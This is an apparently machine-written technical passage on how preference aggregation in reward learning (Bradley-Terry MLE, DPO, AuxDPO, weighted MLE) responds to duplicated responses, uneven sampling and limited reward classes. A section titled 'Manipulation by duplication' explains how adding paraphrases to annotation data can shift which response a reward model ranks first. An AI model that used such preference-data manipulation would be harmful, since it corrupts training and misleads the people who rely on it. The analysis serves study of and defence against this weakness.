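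The datasets before and after the addition must both be representative, meaning that every pair's win rate in the data equals the population's true win rate. Without this condition, robustness would sometimes be undesirable. Suppose the river metaphor has won three of five comparisons with the weaver, and a close paraphrase of the river then wins 50 of 100 against the weaver. Those 100 comparisons are good evidence that the river is no better than the weaver, so the river's reward should fall. With representative data, the win rates are already correct, so comparisons with a copy add no new information.

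A representative dataset can still contain far more comparisons of some pairs than others. The definition therefore suits the proportion form of the regularised MLE, whose rewards depend only on win rates. In the count form, two representative datasets on the same alternatives can give different rewards even without an added copy.

### One copy changes the winner

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the regularised MLE is not robust to approximate clones. Their counterexample has three alternatives and three groups of annotators, each following the Bradley-Terry model with these rewards:

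| | Group 1 (40%) | Group 2 (30%) | Group 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | ln 100 | ln 10 | ln 1 |
| b | ln 10 | ln 1 | ln 100 |
| c | ln 1 | ln 100 | ln 10 |

Groups 1 and 2 prefer a to b at odds of 10 to 1, and Group 3 prefers b to a at odds of 100 to 1. Across the population, a beats b with probability 0.7 × 10/11 + 0.3 × 1/101, which is 0.64. By the same calculation, b beats c with probability 0.64 and c beats a with probability 0.55, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

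Now add an exact copy of c. The copy has the same win rates as c, and the two beat each other half of the time. Each alternative's Borda sum is the total of its win rates, counting one half against itself:

| | Against a | Against b | Against c | Sum | Sum after copying c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

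The copy adds 0.64 to b's Borda sum but only 0.45 to a's, so b overtakes a. In the proportion form, the rewards have the same order as the Borda sums for any λ, so b also replaces a as the alternative with the highest reward.

When the penalty is negligible, a's reward is 0.12 above b's before the copying and 0.10 below it afterwards. The gap has changed by 0.22, so at least one of the two rewards has changed by 0.11 or more. No ε satisfies the definition for δ = 0.1, because even a copy at distance zero violates it. At β = 0.1, the shift reduces the trained policy's odds of producing a rather than b by a factor of about nine.

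The copy doesn't have to be exact. If every annotator's reward for it is within 0.19 of their reward for c, its win rates differ from c's by less than 0.05, because the logistic curve's slope is never above 1/4. b leads a by 0.099, and these differences could reduce that lead by at most 0.095, so b would still come first.

Before the copying, the rewards are in the same order as the groups' average rewards, which are 2.53 for a, 2.30 for b and 2.07 for c. By that standard, the copy makes the result worse in this example. But an even sample of a, b and c is not inherently right, and in another population a sample with duplicates might match the average rewards better.

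Because the majority preferences form a cycle, adding more copies can also put c first, as happens with five versions of a and one each of b and c.

Some voting rules, such as Tideman's ranked pairs, are unaffected by the copy. Ranked pairs accepts the largest majorities first and rejects any later one that contradicts them. Here it accepts that a beats b and b beats c, then rejects c's smaller majority over a. It ranks a first with or without a copy of c. However, it produces only a ranking, and RLHF needs numerical rewards to weigh against the KL penalty.

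### Copying and sampling more often

Adding a copy of c has the same effect as showing annotators c more often. With one copy, the fitted rewards of c and c′ are equal, because they have identical win rates and the best set of rewards is unique. The comparisons of a with c and of a with c′ therefore depend on the same reward gap, and the same holds for b. Comparisons between c and c′ have no effect, because the fit already predicts that they tie. The problem then reduces to one with three alternatives, in which the a–c and b–c pairs count twice as much as a–b.

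Sampling c twice as often as a or b gives the same weights as adding a copy of c. If q(c) = 1/2 and q(a) = q(b) = 1/4, each pair's share is proportional to the product of its two alternatives' sampling probabilities, so a–c and b–c are each twice as common as a–b. The two methods are exactly equivalent without a penalty, but with one, the squared reward of c is counted twice for the copied dataset and once for the oversampled dataset.

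It takes less than a doubling to change the winner. Give a and b a weight of 1 each in the sampling distribution and c a weight of s. The lead of a over b in the weighted Borda sum is then

0.279 − 0.189s,

where 0.279 is a's advantage over b against the opponents a and b, and 0.189 is b's advantage against c. The lead disappears at s ≈ 1.48, which corresponds to c making up about 42% of the samples instead of a third. A language model with a moderate preference for writing c would be enough.

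This matters for deduplication, since merging exact copies may achieve nothing. Suppose every pair of the four alternatives has 100 comparisons. If a developer relabels c′ as c and keeps all the comparisons, the merged alternative simply has twice as many:

| Dataset | a–b | a–c | b–c | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copy | 100 | 100 | 100 | a |
| Copy of c merged, all comparisons kept | 100 | 200 | 200 | b |
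| Copy of c merged, pairs then weighted equally | 100 | 100 | 100 | a |

The counts in the last row are effective counts after weighting. Procaccia and colleagues point out that merging the data of identical alternatives makes the regularised MLE independent of exact clones. This is true of their objective because its proportion form weights each pair equally. Ordinary reward-model training uses the count form, so merging has to be combined with reweighting. Deleting the copy and its comparisons would also work, but it would discard labels that could have reduced noise.

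### Why near-copies are harder to merge

Language models rarely write the same long response twice, so a developer would have to merge responses that are merely similar. One approach is to choose a cut-off distance, treat all responses within it as one alternative, and average their win rates.

Such a rule reduces the effect of near-duplicates but doesn't meet the definition of robustness. Suppose x and y fall within the cut-off, although annotators can tell them apart. The merged alternative gets the average of their win rates. Adding a near-copy of x makes that average count x twice and y once, which shifts the merged alternative's reward. The shift remains however closely the copy matches x. As Procaccia and colleagues note, robustness has to hold for every δ, however small, and preprocessing of this kind can't provide that.

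Responses with similar wording can also differ greatly in value. Inserting "not" into a medical answer, for example, greatly changes its usefulness. The assumption that annotators' rewards change slowly with distance therefore depends on the embedding, and a poor embedding can lead a developer to merge responses that people value very differently.

A reward model must give the same reward to any two responses with the same internal representation, so every reward model merges responses to some extent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from treating distinguishable responses as identical, and the other from disagreements that no single set of rewards can reproduce. A more detailed representation reduces the first part but tends to increase the second. In experiments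 on three preference datasets, the total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate detail. A perfectly fitted model could always ignore the extra detail, so the loss presumably rises beyond that point because of limited data or imperfect training.

### When copies do little or nothing

If a single set of rewards reproduces every win rate, then in the limit of unlimited data and no penalty, neither adding copies nor sampling unevenly changes the reward gaps. This condition holds when annotators share one reward function, and whenever there are only two distinct alternatives. A reversal like the one above therefore needs at least three distinct alternatives.

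A fixed penalty makes copies matter even with a single annotator. Suppose the river beats the weaver 80% of the time, and use the proportion form with λ = 0.1. The fitted gap is about 1.08. Now add an exact copy of the river. The three rewards must sum to zero, so if the gap is g, each river has a reward of g/3 and the weaver has −2g/3. The first-order condition for either river is

0.8 − σ(g) = 0.1 · g/3,

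which gives g ≈ 1.16. The copy has added a second river–weaver pair, so the data now weigh more heavily against the penalty and the rewards shrink less. Copying the weaver instead would give the same gap. With many copies of either one, the gap approaches its unpenalised value of ln 4, about 1.39.

At β = 0.1, the increase in the gap from 1.08 to 1.16 slightly more than doubles the policy's odds of writing about the river. In the count form, with ten comparisons per pair, the gap would rise only from 1.34 to 1.36. A copy cannot reverse the order in either form when everyone shares the same rewards and the data are representative.

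Part of the formal failure is only a change of zero point, because the definition compares the rewards rather than the gaps between them. With a negligible penalty, the river and the weaver have rewards of 0.69 and −0.69. After the river is copied, these become 0.46 and −0.92, since the three rewards must again sum to zero. Both have fallen by 0.23, which violates the definition for any smaller δ, but the gap is still ln 4 and the trained policy would be the same. The three-group example is more worrying because the order of the rewards changes.

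### Irrelevant alternatives

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is a similar-sounding but different condition, about how people choose from a menu. It holds if the ratio between the probabilities of choosing x and y stays the same whatever else is on the menu. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates why this is implausible for text. Suppose half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, and they choose between the words "dog" and "cat". Adding "feline" should leave "dog" at one half and split the other half between the two words for cats. A model that satisfies IIA and gives all three words equal rewards predicts that each will be chosen a third of the time.

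The assumption causes errors when annotators pick one response from three or more. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea and 40% another, and every menu offers two versions of the popular idea and one of the other. The two versions split the popular idea's votes, so the choice probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The usual extension of Bradley-Terry to longer menus makes each response's probability proportional to exp(reward), so it gives the less popular idea a reward ln(4/3), or about 0.29, higher than either version of the popular one.

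Pairwise comparisons remove the vote splitting in this example. The popular idea wins 60% of its comparisons with the other idea, however many versions exist, and gets a reward 0.41 higher. Xu and colleagues study populations with only two kinds of response, so a single difference in reward is always enough to fit the comparisons. Procaccia and colleagues' reversal does occur with pairs, but it needs three distinct alternatives. Breaking a ranking into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did, prevents vote splitting, but the fitted rewards still depend on which responses are compared and how often.

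Xu and colleagues also work out when the popular idea gets the lower reward. If the responses on each menu are independent samples from a language model, this happens when the idea's share of the population is smaller than its average share of the places on menus that contain both ideas. For pairs, that average is always one half. On larger menus, the model's tendency to produce what most people want raises the average and causes the failure. With menus of four and a model that writes the popular idea 80% of the time, the average is 66%, so an idea with 60% support gets the lower reward.

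They then trained reward models on answers to a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, with instructions that favoured informative answers 70% of the time and concise ones 30%. When each menu had one response from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, the trained model chose the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. When each menu had one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50%. The simulated annotators still chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time, but if that support divides evenly, each of the three gets 23%, against 30% for the GPT-3.5 response. The experiment shows that a neural reward model can make the error that the theory predicts, though one prompt isn't enough to tell how common the problem is.

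The number of possible phrasings can matter even with pairs if a method uses the policy's own log-probability as the reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea, which has ten equivalent phrasings, to another, which has 100. Each phrasing of the first idea becomes 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the second, so the first idea appears only 15/115, or 13%, of the time. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, which have more possible phrasings. DPO divides the policy's probability by the reference model's, so the number of phrasings affects its result only through what the reference model already tends to write.

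### Whether frequency should count

One could object that the number of versions is informative. If a language model writes about rivers in most of its answers, a response that beats the river answers is an improvement for most users. An estimator that treated all the river answers as one would understate how often people prefer that response.

This works only if the sample comes from the model that the developer wants to beat, as with the defence of the Borda score. Halpern and colleagues observe that the number of versions of an answer often reflects sampling and filtering as much as human preference.

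The Bradley-Terry fit doesn't treat an answer's frequency as evidence that the answer is good. Frequency might be such evidence, for example when several independent attempts at a maths problem reach the same result. In the fit, though, more copies of an answer mainly help the answers that beat it. In the three-group example, the extra copy of c moved b into first place and left c last. If a developer does regard frequency as a sign of quality, the KL penalty already accounts for it, because the trained policy's probabilities start from those of the reference model.

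Borda's reasoning helps explain the difficulty. According to Tideman, Borda held that each candidate a voter ranks below x should add equally to the estimate of x's merit. This is reasonable if those candidates are distinct. But beating ten paraphrases of one poor answer is hardly ten times as impressive as beating that answer once, at least when the win rate against it is already known.

### Manipulation by duplication

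Elkind and colleagues study cloning as a campaign tool. They prove that if voters rank the clones in a favourable order, cloning can make a losing candidate win under the Borda rule, unless every voter prefers the same rival to that candidate. The campaign adds many clones of its own candidate. If all voters rank the clones in the same order, the top clone gets one point from every voter for each of the other clones.

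This trick works poorly on reward models. Annotators who value two paraphrases almost equally choose each about half the time. Adding a copy of x therefore adds about one half to x's Borda sum, and adds the probability that y beats x to the sum of each other alternative y. This helps x against alternatives it usually beats and hurts it against those that usually beat it.

Copying a third alternative can help a candidate more than copying the candidate itself. Elkind and colleagues give an election with four voters, three of whom rank the candidates a, c, b, d and one of whom ranks them d, c, b, a. The Borda scores are 9 for a and 8 for c. Replacing b with three clones raises a's score to 15 and c's to 16, however the voters order the clones, because all four voters rank c above b but only three rank a above b. Cloning c itself can't guarantee a win. The majority preferences contain no cycle,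 and three of the four voters rank a first.

The same tactic works on reward models. Someone can promote x over its rival by adding copies of a response that x beats more often than the rival does. In the three-group example, a supporter of b would add a paraphrase of c. All the annotators could answer honestly, so checking for careless or dishonest labels would find nothing wrong.

The attacker needs some control over which responses annotators see and a rough idea of what annotators prefer. A single copy also has little influence on a large set. Among 50 distinct responses, it makes up about 2% of each average, so it can change the order only if the competitors are already close.

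Leaderboards that rank language models by average win rate have the same weakness, since a developer can enter several similar models. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) contrasts this with a rule that compares two models by the number of tasks on which one does at least as well as the other. Adding or removing a third model cannot affect that comparison. However, majorities can form a cycle, as a, b and c do, and then there is no overall winner.

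If every response has its own free reward, neither copying nor uneven sampling can reverse a unanimous preference. But when the reward model has fewer degrees of freedom, slightly altered duplicates can lead it to rank a response below one that every annotator likes less, as *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) describes.

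## When the reward function cannot fit every pair

The results on Borda scores and near-duplicates assume that each alternative's reward can be set independently. A reward model instead computes all its rewards from the same weights, so changing one response's reward usually changes others. If no choice of weights reproduces every win rate, fitting some pairs better means fitting others worse, and the pairs with the most comparisons have the most influence on the fit. This can happen even if all annotators share one reward function and choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. More data doesn't help, because the reward model still can't match every win rate.

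Training only a linear head on a language model's fixed embeddings restricts the rewards in this way. DPO restricts them too, because it computes rewards from the policy, and a policy with a limited number of weights can't produce every combination of rewards.

### Three responses and one parameter

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) works through a case with three responses, here called the river, weaver and pickpocket metaphors, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. All annotators share these rewards, so the weaver should come first. The policy has one parameter, θ, and produces the river, weaver and pickpocket metaphors with probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each has probability one third.

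DPO treats β log(policy probability / starting probability) as the reward. For β = 1, which reproduces the published numbers, the three rewards are θ, −θ and 0, apart from an added constant. The river and the weaver are therefore always on opposite sides of the pickpocket, at equal distances from it, whereas the true rewards put both above it. A different θ fits each pair:

| Pair | True reward gap | Gap under the policy | θ that fits this pair exactly |
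|---|---|---|---|
| River minus weaver | −1 | 2θ | −0.5 |
| River minus pickpocket | 1 | θ | 1 |
| Weaver minus pickpocket | 2 | −θ | −2 |

The fitted θ is a compromise that depends on how many comparisons each pair has. The counts below are for river–weaver, weaver–pickpocket and river–pickpocket, in that order:

| Comparisons | θ | River | Weaver | Pickpocket | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
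| Before training | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.90 |

With counts of 5, 5 and 50, training makes the weaver, the best metaphor, the least likely of the three and leaves the policy worse on average than before. The fifty river–pickpocket comparisons are correct, since the river is better than the pickpocket. But this policy can only raise the river above the pickpocket by pushing the weaver below both.

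The order of river and weaver flips once the number of river–pickpocket comparisons exceeds twice the number of river–weaver comparisons plus 1.65 times the number of weaver–pickpocket comparisons. With five comparisons of each of the other two pairs, 19 river–pickpocket comparisons are enough. Only the proportions matter, because the calculation uses the true win probabilities, so 50,000 river–pickpocket comparisons and 5,000 of each other pair would give the same wrong answer as 50 and 5. Good coverage doesn't prevent the flip. Gopalan and colleagues point out that the starting policy gives every response a probability of one third, which satisfies a coverage condition that earlier work on DPO had considered important.

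### The geometry

If we fix the pickpocket's reward at zero, any reward function for the three metaphors is a point in a plane, with the river's reward on one axis and the weaver's on the other. The true rewards are (1, 2). The policy can only reach points on the line where the two rewards are equal and opposite, and (1, 2) is not on that line.

DPO chooses the point on the line that minimises the same count-weighted sum of KL divergences as the fit for annotators who disagree. Unlike in that case, the true rewards would make every term zero, but the policy can't express them because they are not on the line. If they were, DPO would recover them whatever the counts. Instead, the counts determine which point DPO chooses, and varying them can produce any point between (−2, 2) and (1, −1).

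The rewards a language model can represent with different weights form a curved surface in a space with one dimension for each prompt-response pair. Gopalan and colleagues treat this surface as flat near the starting policy, which is accurate when a large β keeps the policy from moving far.

The nearest point also need not give the best available policy. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that when the class is misspecified, training selects the member that best predicts the preferences, and this may give a worse policy than another member would. The paper's guarantees assume that the class contains the optimal policy.

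A separate reward model avoids the problem in this example. With a free reward for each metaphor, it would learn the gaps between 1, 2 and 0 from either dataset, and reinforcement learning would then search for the best θ. The average reward couldn't fall below its starting value, because staying at θ = 0 is always possible and has zero KL divergence. This advantage depends on the reward model being more flexible than the policy. A reward model that could only output θ, −θ and 0 would fail in the same way as DPO.

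### AuxDPO

The fix that Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, adds a trainable number δ(x) to the reward of each response in the data. If these offsets were unrestricted, they could explain all the choices by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires that

Σ π₀(x) · δ(x) · ∇log π₀(x) = 0,

where π₀ is the starting policy and ∇ is the gradient with respect to its weights. The sum is the direction in which the offsets, if they were rewards, would move the policy. Setting it to zero means that the offsets can improve the fit without hiding anything the policy should learn, at least for small changes to the policy.

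In the three-metaphor example, a small increase in θ moves probability from the weaver to the river and leaves the pickpocket's unchanged. A bonus shared by the river and the weaver therefore doesn't change the best θ, so the constraint makes their offsets equal. With the pickpocket's offset set to zero, the fit needs θ + δ = 1 and −θ + δ = 2, which gives δ = 1.5 and θ = −0.5. These values match all three pairs exactly, so the counts no longer matter. With either dataset, the weaver's probability is 0.51 and the average true reward is 1.20. Two other DPO variants, IPO and DPOP, still put the river first with the 5, 5 and 50 counts.

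But AuxDPO's solution is optimal only in the large-β approximation. With β = 1, directly maximising average reward minus the KL penalty gives θ ≈ −1.0 and a probability of 0.66 for the weaver. AuxDPO removes the dependence on the counts in this example, but it moves the policy only about half as far as it should.

Gopalan and colleagues also trained three language models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the better of two responses on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, and RewardBench 2, a test for reward models. Some models trained on part of the benchmark itself, and others on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data, although IPO did better than AuxDPO in one of them. Here are the changes in accuracy relative to the starting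 model, for RewardBench 2 after training on UltraFeedback:

| Model | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | +14.3% | +32.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | +14.1% | +43.3% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | −8.2% | +18.4% |

They also had the 8-billion-parameter model write its own answers to MMLU-Pro. Accuracy was 25.4% before training. Training on UltraFeedback raised it to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. Training on MMLU-Pro questions raised it to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

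It's less clear that AuxDPO works for the reason the theory gives. UltraFeedback has about 340,000 pairs, so at most 680,000 responses, and the largest model has 8 billion trainable weights. With so many more weights than responses, the gradients for different responses are probably linearly independent, in which case only offsets of zero satisfy the constraint exactly. The implementation for large models enforces the constraint loosely, batch by batch, and is designed to keep the offsets away from zero. The gains might therefore come from some other regularising effect.

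One result does support the original explanation. When Gopalan and colleagues trained only the last layer or a small adapter, which restricts the policy much more, AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO. None of the language-model experiments varied the number of comparisons per pair, so we can't tell from them how much of DPO's error came from unbalanced data.

### Ranking a response below one that everyone likes less

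In the example above, the policy can't reproduce anyone's preferences. But Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that a fitted linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference even if each annotator's ranking matches some linear reward and every pair has the same number of comparisons. Their theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and other common convex losses, such as the hinge loss. Their construction uses six responses, three of them close copies of the others. Hollender and Kraiczy note that four responses are enough.

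The same idea works with four responses that differ only in length and accuracy, measured relative to C:

| Response | Length | Accuracy | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1.07 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.43 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Suppose 70% of annotators like both length and accuracy, with a weight of 1 on each. The other 30% dislike length, with a weight of −1, but also like accuracy, with a weight of 0.5. Everyone ranks the responses strictly by these weights, so the majority's order is A, B, D, C and the minority's is D, C, B, A. Both groups prefer D to C.

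The Bradley-Terry fit gives length a weight of 0.43 and accuracy a weight of −0.215, so it ranks D below C. The negative weight comes from response A. A's length advantage over C is three times B's, but A beats C no more often than B does, because the same 70% of annotators prefer the longer response each time. If length alone determined the reward, a weight large enough to explain B's wins would predict far too many for A. A is the only response with high accuracy, so the fit can lower A's reward without lowering B's only by giving accuracy a negative weight.

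The comparison between C and D pushes the accuracy weight in the opposite direction but has little influence. Their accuracy differs by only 0.1, so even a large change in the weight hardly changes the gap between their rewards, though it changes A's reward a lot. Halpern and colleagues say that comparisons have more influence if many of them involve the same kind of difference or if their feature differences are large, and that a unanimous comparison may meet neither condition.

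With free rewards, D would rank above C because it has the higher Borda score. The linear fit also fails to follow the majority, whose own ranking puts D above C. (In the published proof by Ge and colleagues, one group's weights do not produce the ranking stated for it. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report that a different choice of weights repairs the argument.)

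A single annotator can cause a reversal if the weights have a fixed total size, which Hollender and Kraiczy compare to a budget. Suppose one annotator gives accuracy twice the weight of length and compares three responses with lengths and accuracies of (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). If the two fitted weights must form a vector of length 1, the best fit is about 0.998 for length and 0.055 for accuracy. Almost the whole budget goes to the length weight because two of the three comparisons have large differences in length, and the fit reverses the annotator's preference for the third response over the second. Disagreement between annotators has a similar effect without an explicit limit, because large weights make the loss very high for annotators with the opposite preference.

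Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often reversals occur in real rankings. In the Habermas Machine dataset, groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a question of public debate. A linear Bradley-Terry reward on fixed 768-dimensional embeddings, fitted to 500 of these questions at a time, reversed 2.2% of the pairs on which all five people agreed and 22.7% of the pairs on which only a majority agreed. A linear reward fitted with a direct penalty on reversed pairs reversed only 0.4% and 1.7%, so most of the errors came from the loss function and not from the limits of linear rewards. These figures are for the pairs used in fitting, so they don't show which reward would do better on new statements.

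### Whether a large network escapes the problem

Real reward models are far more flexible than a linear function of two features, and developers often train the embeddings as well as the final layer. Hollender and Kraiczy show that the Bradley-Terry fit can still reverse a unanimous preference on some datasets when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two (with a suitable limit on the size of the weights). They prove this by placing enough other responses around a pair of almost identical responses to determine the fitted function near that pair, and arranging them so that the function slopes the wrong way. They conjecture that the same holds for transformers of any fixed size.

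These theorems start with a fixed reward class and construct a dataset on which it fails. The dataset grows with the class. The construction needs 8 responses for polynomials of degree 2 and about 1.5 million for a network of width 100. In both cases it also needs complete rankings from annotators who disagree about nearly everything. A given dataset may well be harmless for a large enough network.

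Nasipuri and colleagues show that a linear head with d features can produce any ranking of up to d + 1 responses, provided the responses' feature vectors are affinely independent. With 768 features, that is 769 responses, many more than annotators ever compare for one prompt. But the same head must score the responses to every prompt. The paper's 500 questions, with four statements each, have 1,500 independent reward gaps, about twice the number of weights in the head. A network with billions of trainable weights has far more weights than gaps.

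A large network is probably flexible enough to fit every pair in its training data if training continues for long enough. But developers usually stop after a single pass to avoid overfitting, and by then the network has learned common patterns better than rare ones. It is therefore less flexible in practice than would be expected from its number of weights.

A more flexible reward function also can't remove the misfit that arises when annotators disagree. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses that misfit separately from the errors due to a restricted class and to limited data. Dong and colleagues note that training the embeddings and the reward together may not find the level of detail that minimises the total loss.

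### Pairs that annotators never compared

A reward model can score responses that annotators have never seen only because responses share weights. The same sharing can spread an error from the training data to new responses. In the length-and-accuracy example, the mistake about C and D is a reward gap of just 0.02. But if the policy writes a response as short as C and as accurate as A, the fit scores it 0.215 below C, even though all annotators would prefer it to C. At β = 0.1, training would cut its odds relative to C by a factor of about nine.

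The reward model's scores for new responses depend mostly on the kinds of comparison that are most common in the data. Suppose that 95% of comparisons are in English, where annotators choose the longer response 70% of the time, and 5% are in another language, where they choose it only 30% of the time. If the reward depends only on length, and the two responses always differ in length by the same amount, the fitted model predicts that the longer one wins 68% of the time in both languages. This is close to the actual rate for English but far too high for the other language, even though annotators within each language agree.

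A more flexible network, which can learn a separate effect of length for each language, would fit both given enough comparisons. But its predictions for a third language with no comparisons would still depend on what it learned from the other languages, mostly English. If people who use the third language also prefer short answers, the training loss will not show the error.

Hollender and Kraiczy give a condition under which a fitted linear reward agrees with the annotators whenever they are unanimous, even on pairs that nobody has compared. They represent each comparison by the difference between the two responses' features. The result holds if these differences all have the same length and point in all directions equally often, and at least two annotators have different preferences. If the directions are uniform but the lengths vary with direction, the reward can contradict a unanimous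 preference. Real preference data are far from uniform, since responses sampled from one language model tend to differ in the same few ways.

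## Reweighting the data or changing the objective

When annotators disagree, the fitted rewards follow the Borda score, which depends on which opponents were sampled. A developer can weight the data to represent a chosen mix of opponents, or train the policy on win rates without fitting rewards. Recording who gave each label also lets the developer model the disagreement itself.

### The weighted MLE

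Procaccia and colleagues propose a weighted MLE, in which responses with many close neighbours count for less. Each response is again a vector of features. The developer chooses a response space S, a region meant to contain every possible response. The weight ω(x) of a response x is the share of S that lies nearer to x than to any other response in the data, with ties split evenly, so the weights add up to 1.

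The weighted MLE is the set of rewards that maximises

Σ ω(x) · ω(y) · p(x,y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)) − (λ/2) Σ ω(x) · r(x)²,

where p(x,y) is the observed win rate. The weights multiply the penalty as well as the likelihood, so two copies with half the original weight each have the same total influence on the fit as the original had.

Setting the derivative for x to zero and dividing by ω(x) gives

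Σ ω(y) · [p(x,y) − σ(r(x) − r(y))] = λ r(x).

For any λ, the rewards therefore put responses in the same order as the weighted Borda score, Σ ω(y) · p(x,y). This is the ordinary Borda score when each opponent y is drawn with probability ω(y), the probability that y is the response nearest to a random point in S.

With m equally weighted responses, the weighted objective is 1/m² times the proportion form with a penalty of mλ. The weighted and standard estimates are therefore equal only if the weighted version uses a λ that is m times smaller, although Procaccia and colleagues say that they are equal whenever the weights are equal. With λ = 0.1 for both, a single pair with an 80% win rate has a reward gap of 0.90 in the weighted version and 1.08 in the standard one.

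The weighted penalty also makes the weighted average of the rewards zero so that, unlike in the standard fit, an exact copy doesn't shift the zero point or weaken the shrinkage.

### A worked example

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with three responses at corners of the unit square. The response at (1, 0) is nearest to a quarter of the square, and the other two share the rest equally. They then add a near-copy of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1):

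| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

Most of the near-copy's weight comes from the original. Their combined weight is 0.420, slightly more than the original had alone, and the other two responses lose little.

Weighting can keep a's reward above b's in the three-group population where copying c moved b ahead of a. With a at (0, 0), b at (1, 0) and c at (1, 1), a's weighted Borda score is 0.016 above b's before the copying. Adding a copy at (0.9, 1) with the same win rates as c cuts this lead to 0.0015. If the copy is closer to c, the lead is closer to 0.016. Without weights, the copy would put b ahead by 0.025 wherever it was placed.

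### The robustness theorem

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted MLE is robust to approximate clones if each annotator's rewards for any two responses differ by at most K times the distance between them. The proof adds a response x′ at distance ε from x and goes from the old fit to the new one in three steps.

1. Move the weights. Keep the original responses but use the new weights, counting the weight of x′ as part of x's. The boundaries between regions move by an amount proportional to ε, so the weights change by at most a constant times ε. Because the penalty makes the objective curve, the rewards change by at most a constant times √ε.
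2. Split x into x and x′, with identical win rates. The first-order conditions show that both get the reward x had, and that the other rewards stay the same.
3. Give x′ its true win rates. These differ from x's by at most Kε/4, because the slope of the logistic function is never above 1/4. The rewards again change by at most a constant times √ε.

Every change therefore stays below δ if ε is below some constant times δ². The constant depends on λ and the responses already in the data, and it can be very small.

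The third step of the published proof has a gap. It measures the curvature by the smallest weight in the original data, but a new weight can be far smaller. If the near-copy in the square is at (1 − ε, 1), the weight of (1, 1) falls to ε/4, so the curvature goes to zero with ε. The theorem still holds. Subtracting the first-order conditions for x and x′ shows that their rewards differ by at most Kε/(4λ), whatever their weights. At least one of the two points has at least half of their combined weight, so the curvature argument works for that point, and the other point's reward must be close to that point's reward.

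### The result depends on the geometry

Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only for the chosen embedding, distance measure and response space. Developers therefore have to decide when two responses count as close, although they no longer have to find duplicates.

This choice can change which response wins. In the three-group population, b overtakes a once c has more than about 42% of the weight. With a, b and c at the same three corners, doubling the scale of the vertical feature raises c's weight from 37.5% to 46.9%, which puts b first. Extending the square upwards by 0.09 also puts b first, because c is the nearest response to all the added space. Neither change adds a duplicate or alters anyone's preferences.

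Procaccia and colleagues interpret the weighted objective as an approximation to the objective we would have with data on every response in S. The approximation gives each missing response the win rates and reward of its nearest neighbour in the data. This is reasonable if S contains only plausible answers, but most points in an embedding space don't correspond to any text. They consider both the unit cube and a smaller S, in which every coordinate must be within a factor of two of the same coordinate of some observed response.

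An isolated response is assigned all the empty space around it. If the response is gibberish, this does little harm, because every sensible answer almost always beats it and so gains about the same amount. An unusual answer that divides annotators affects the ranking more. A supporter of b could no longer help b by adding paraphrases of c, but might help it by adding, in an empty part of S, a single answer that b beats more often than a does.

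### Many features, few comparisons

Exact volumes are impractical to compute with many features. In their case study, Procaccia and colleagues draw 100,000 random points from S and count how many are nearest to each response. The precision of this estimate depends on the number of points, not the number of features. With 2,000 responses, each gets only 50 points on average, so a typical weight has a sampling error of about 14%.

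A larger problem is that nearly all the sampled points lie far outside the cloud of responses. With 1,500 features, as in the case study, a random point in the unit cube is typically at least 11 units from any given response, while text embeddings usually have length 1 and so are at most 2 units apart. Most of the weight therefore goes to responses at the edge of the cloud nearest those points. Near-copies still share their weight, so the theorem still holds, but the weights of clearly different responses may have little to do with how distinctive they are.

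The theorem also requires comparisons between every pair of responses, whereas most responses in real data appear in only one comparison. This may matter less than it seems if the pairs are random. Suppose N responses fall into clusters, and annotators compare N/2 random pairs. If a cluster has a share q of the responses and a total weight W, its members have an average weight of W/(Nq). The expected number of comparisons between two clusters is N · q₁ · q₂, and each comparison has an average weight of W₁W₂/(N² · q₁ · q₂). Their expected total weight is therefore W₁W₂/N, which does not depend on the clusters' shares of the responses. The likelihood is smaller by a factor of about N than with all pairs compared, so λ would have to shrink by the same factor.

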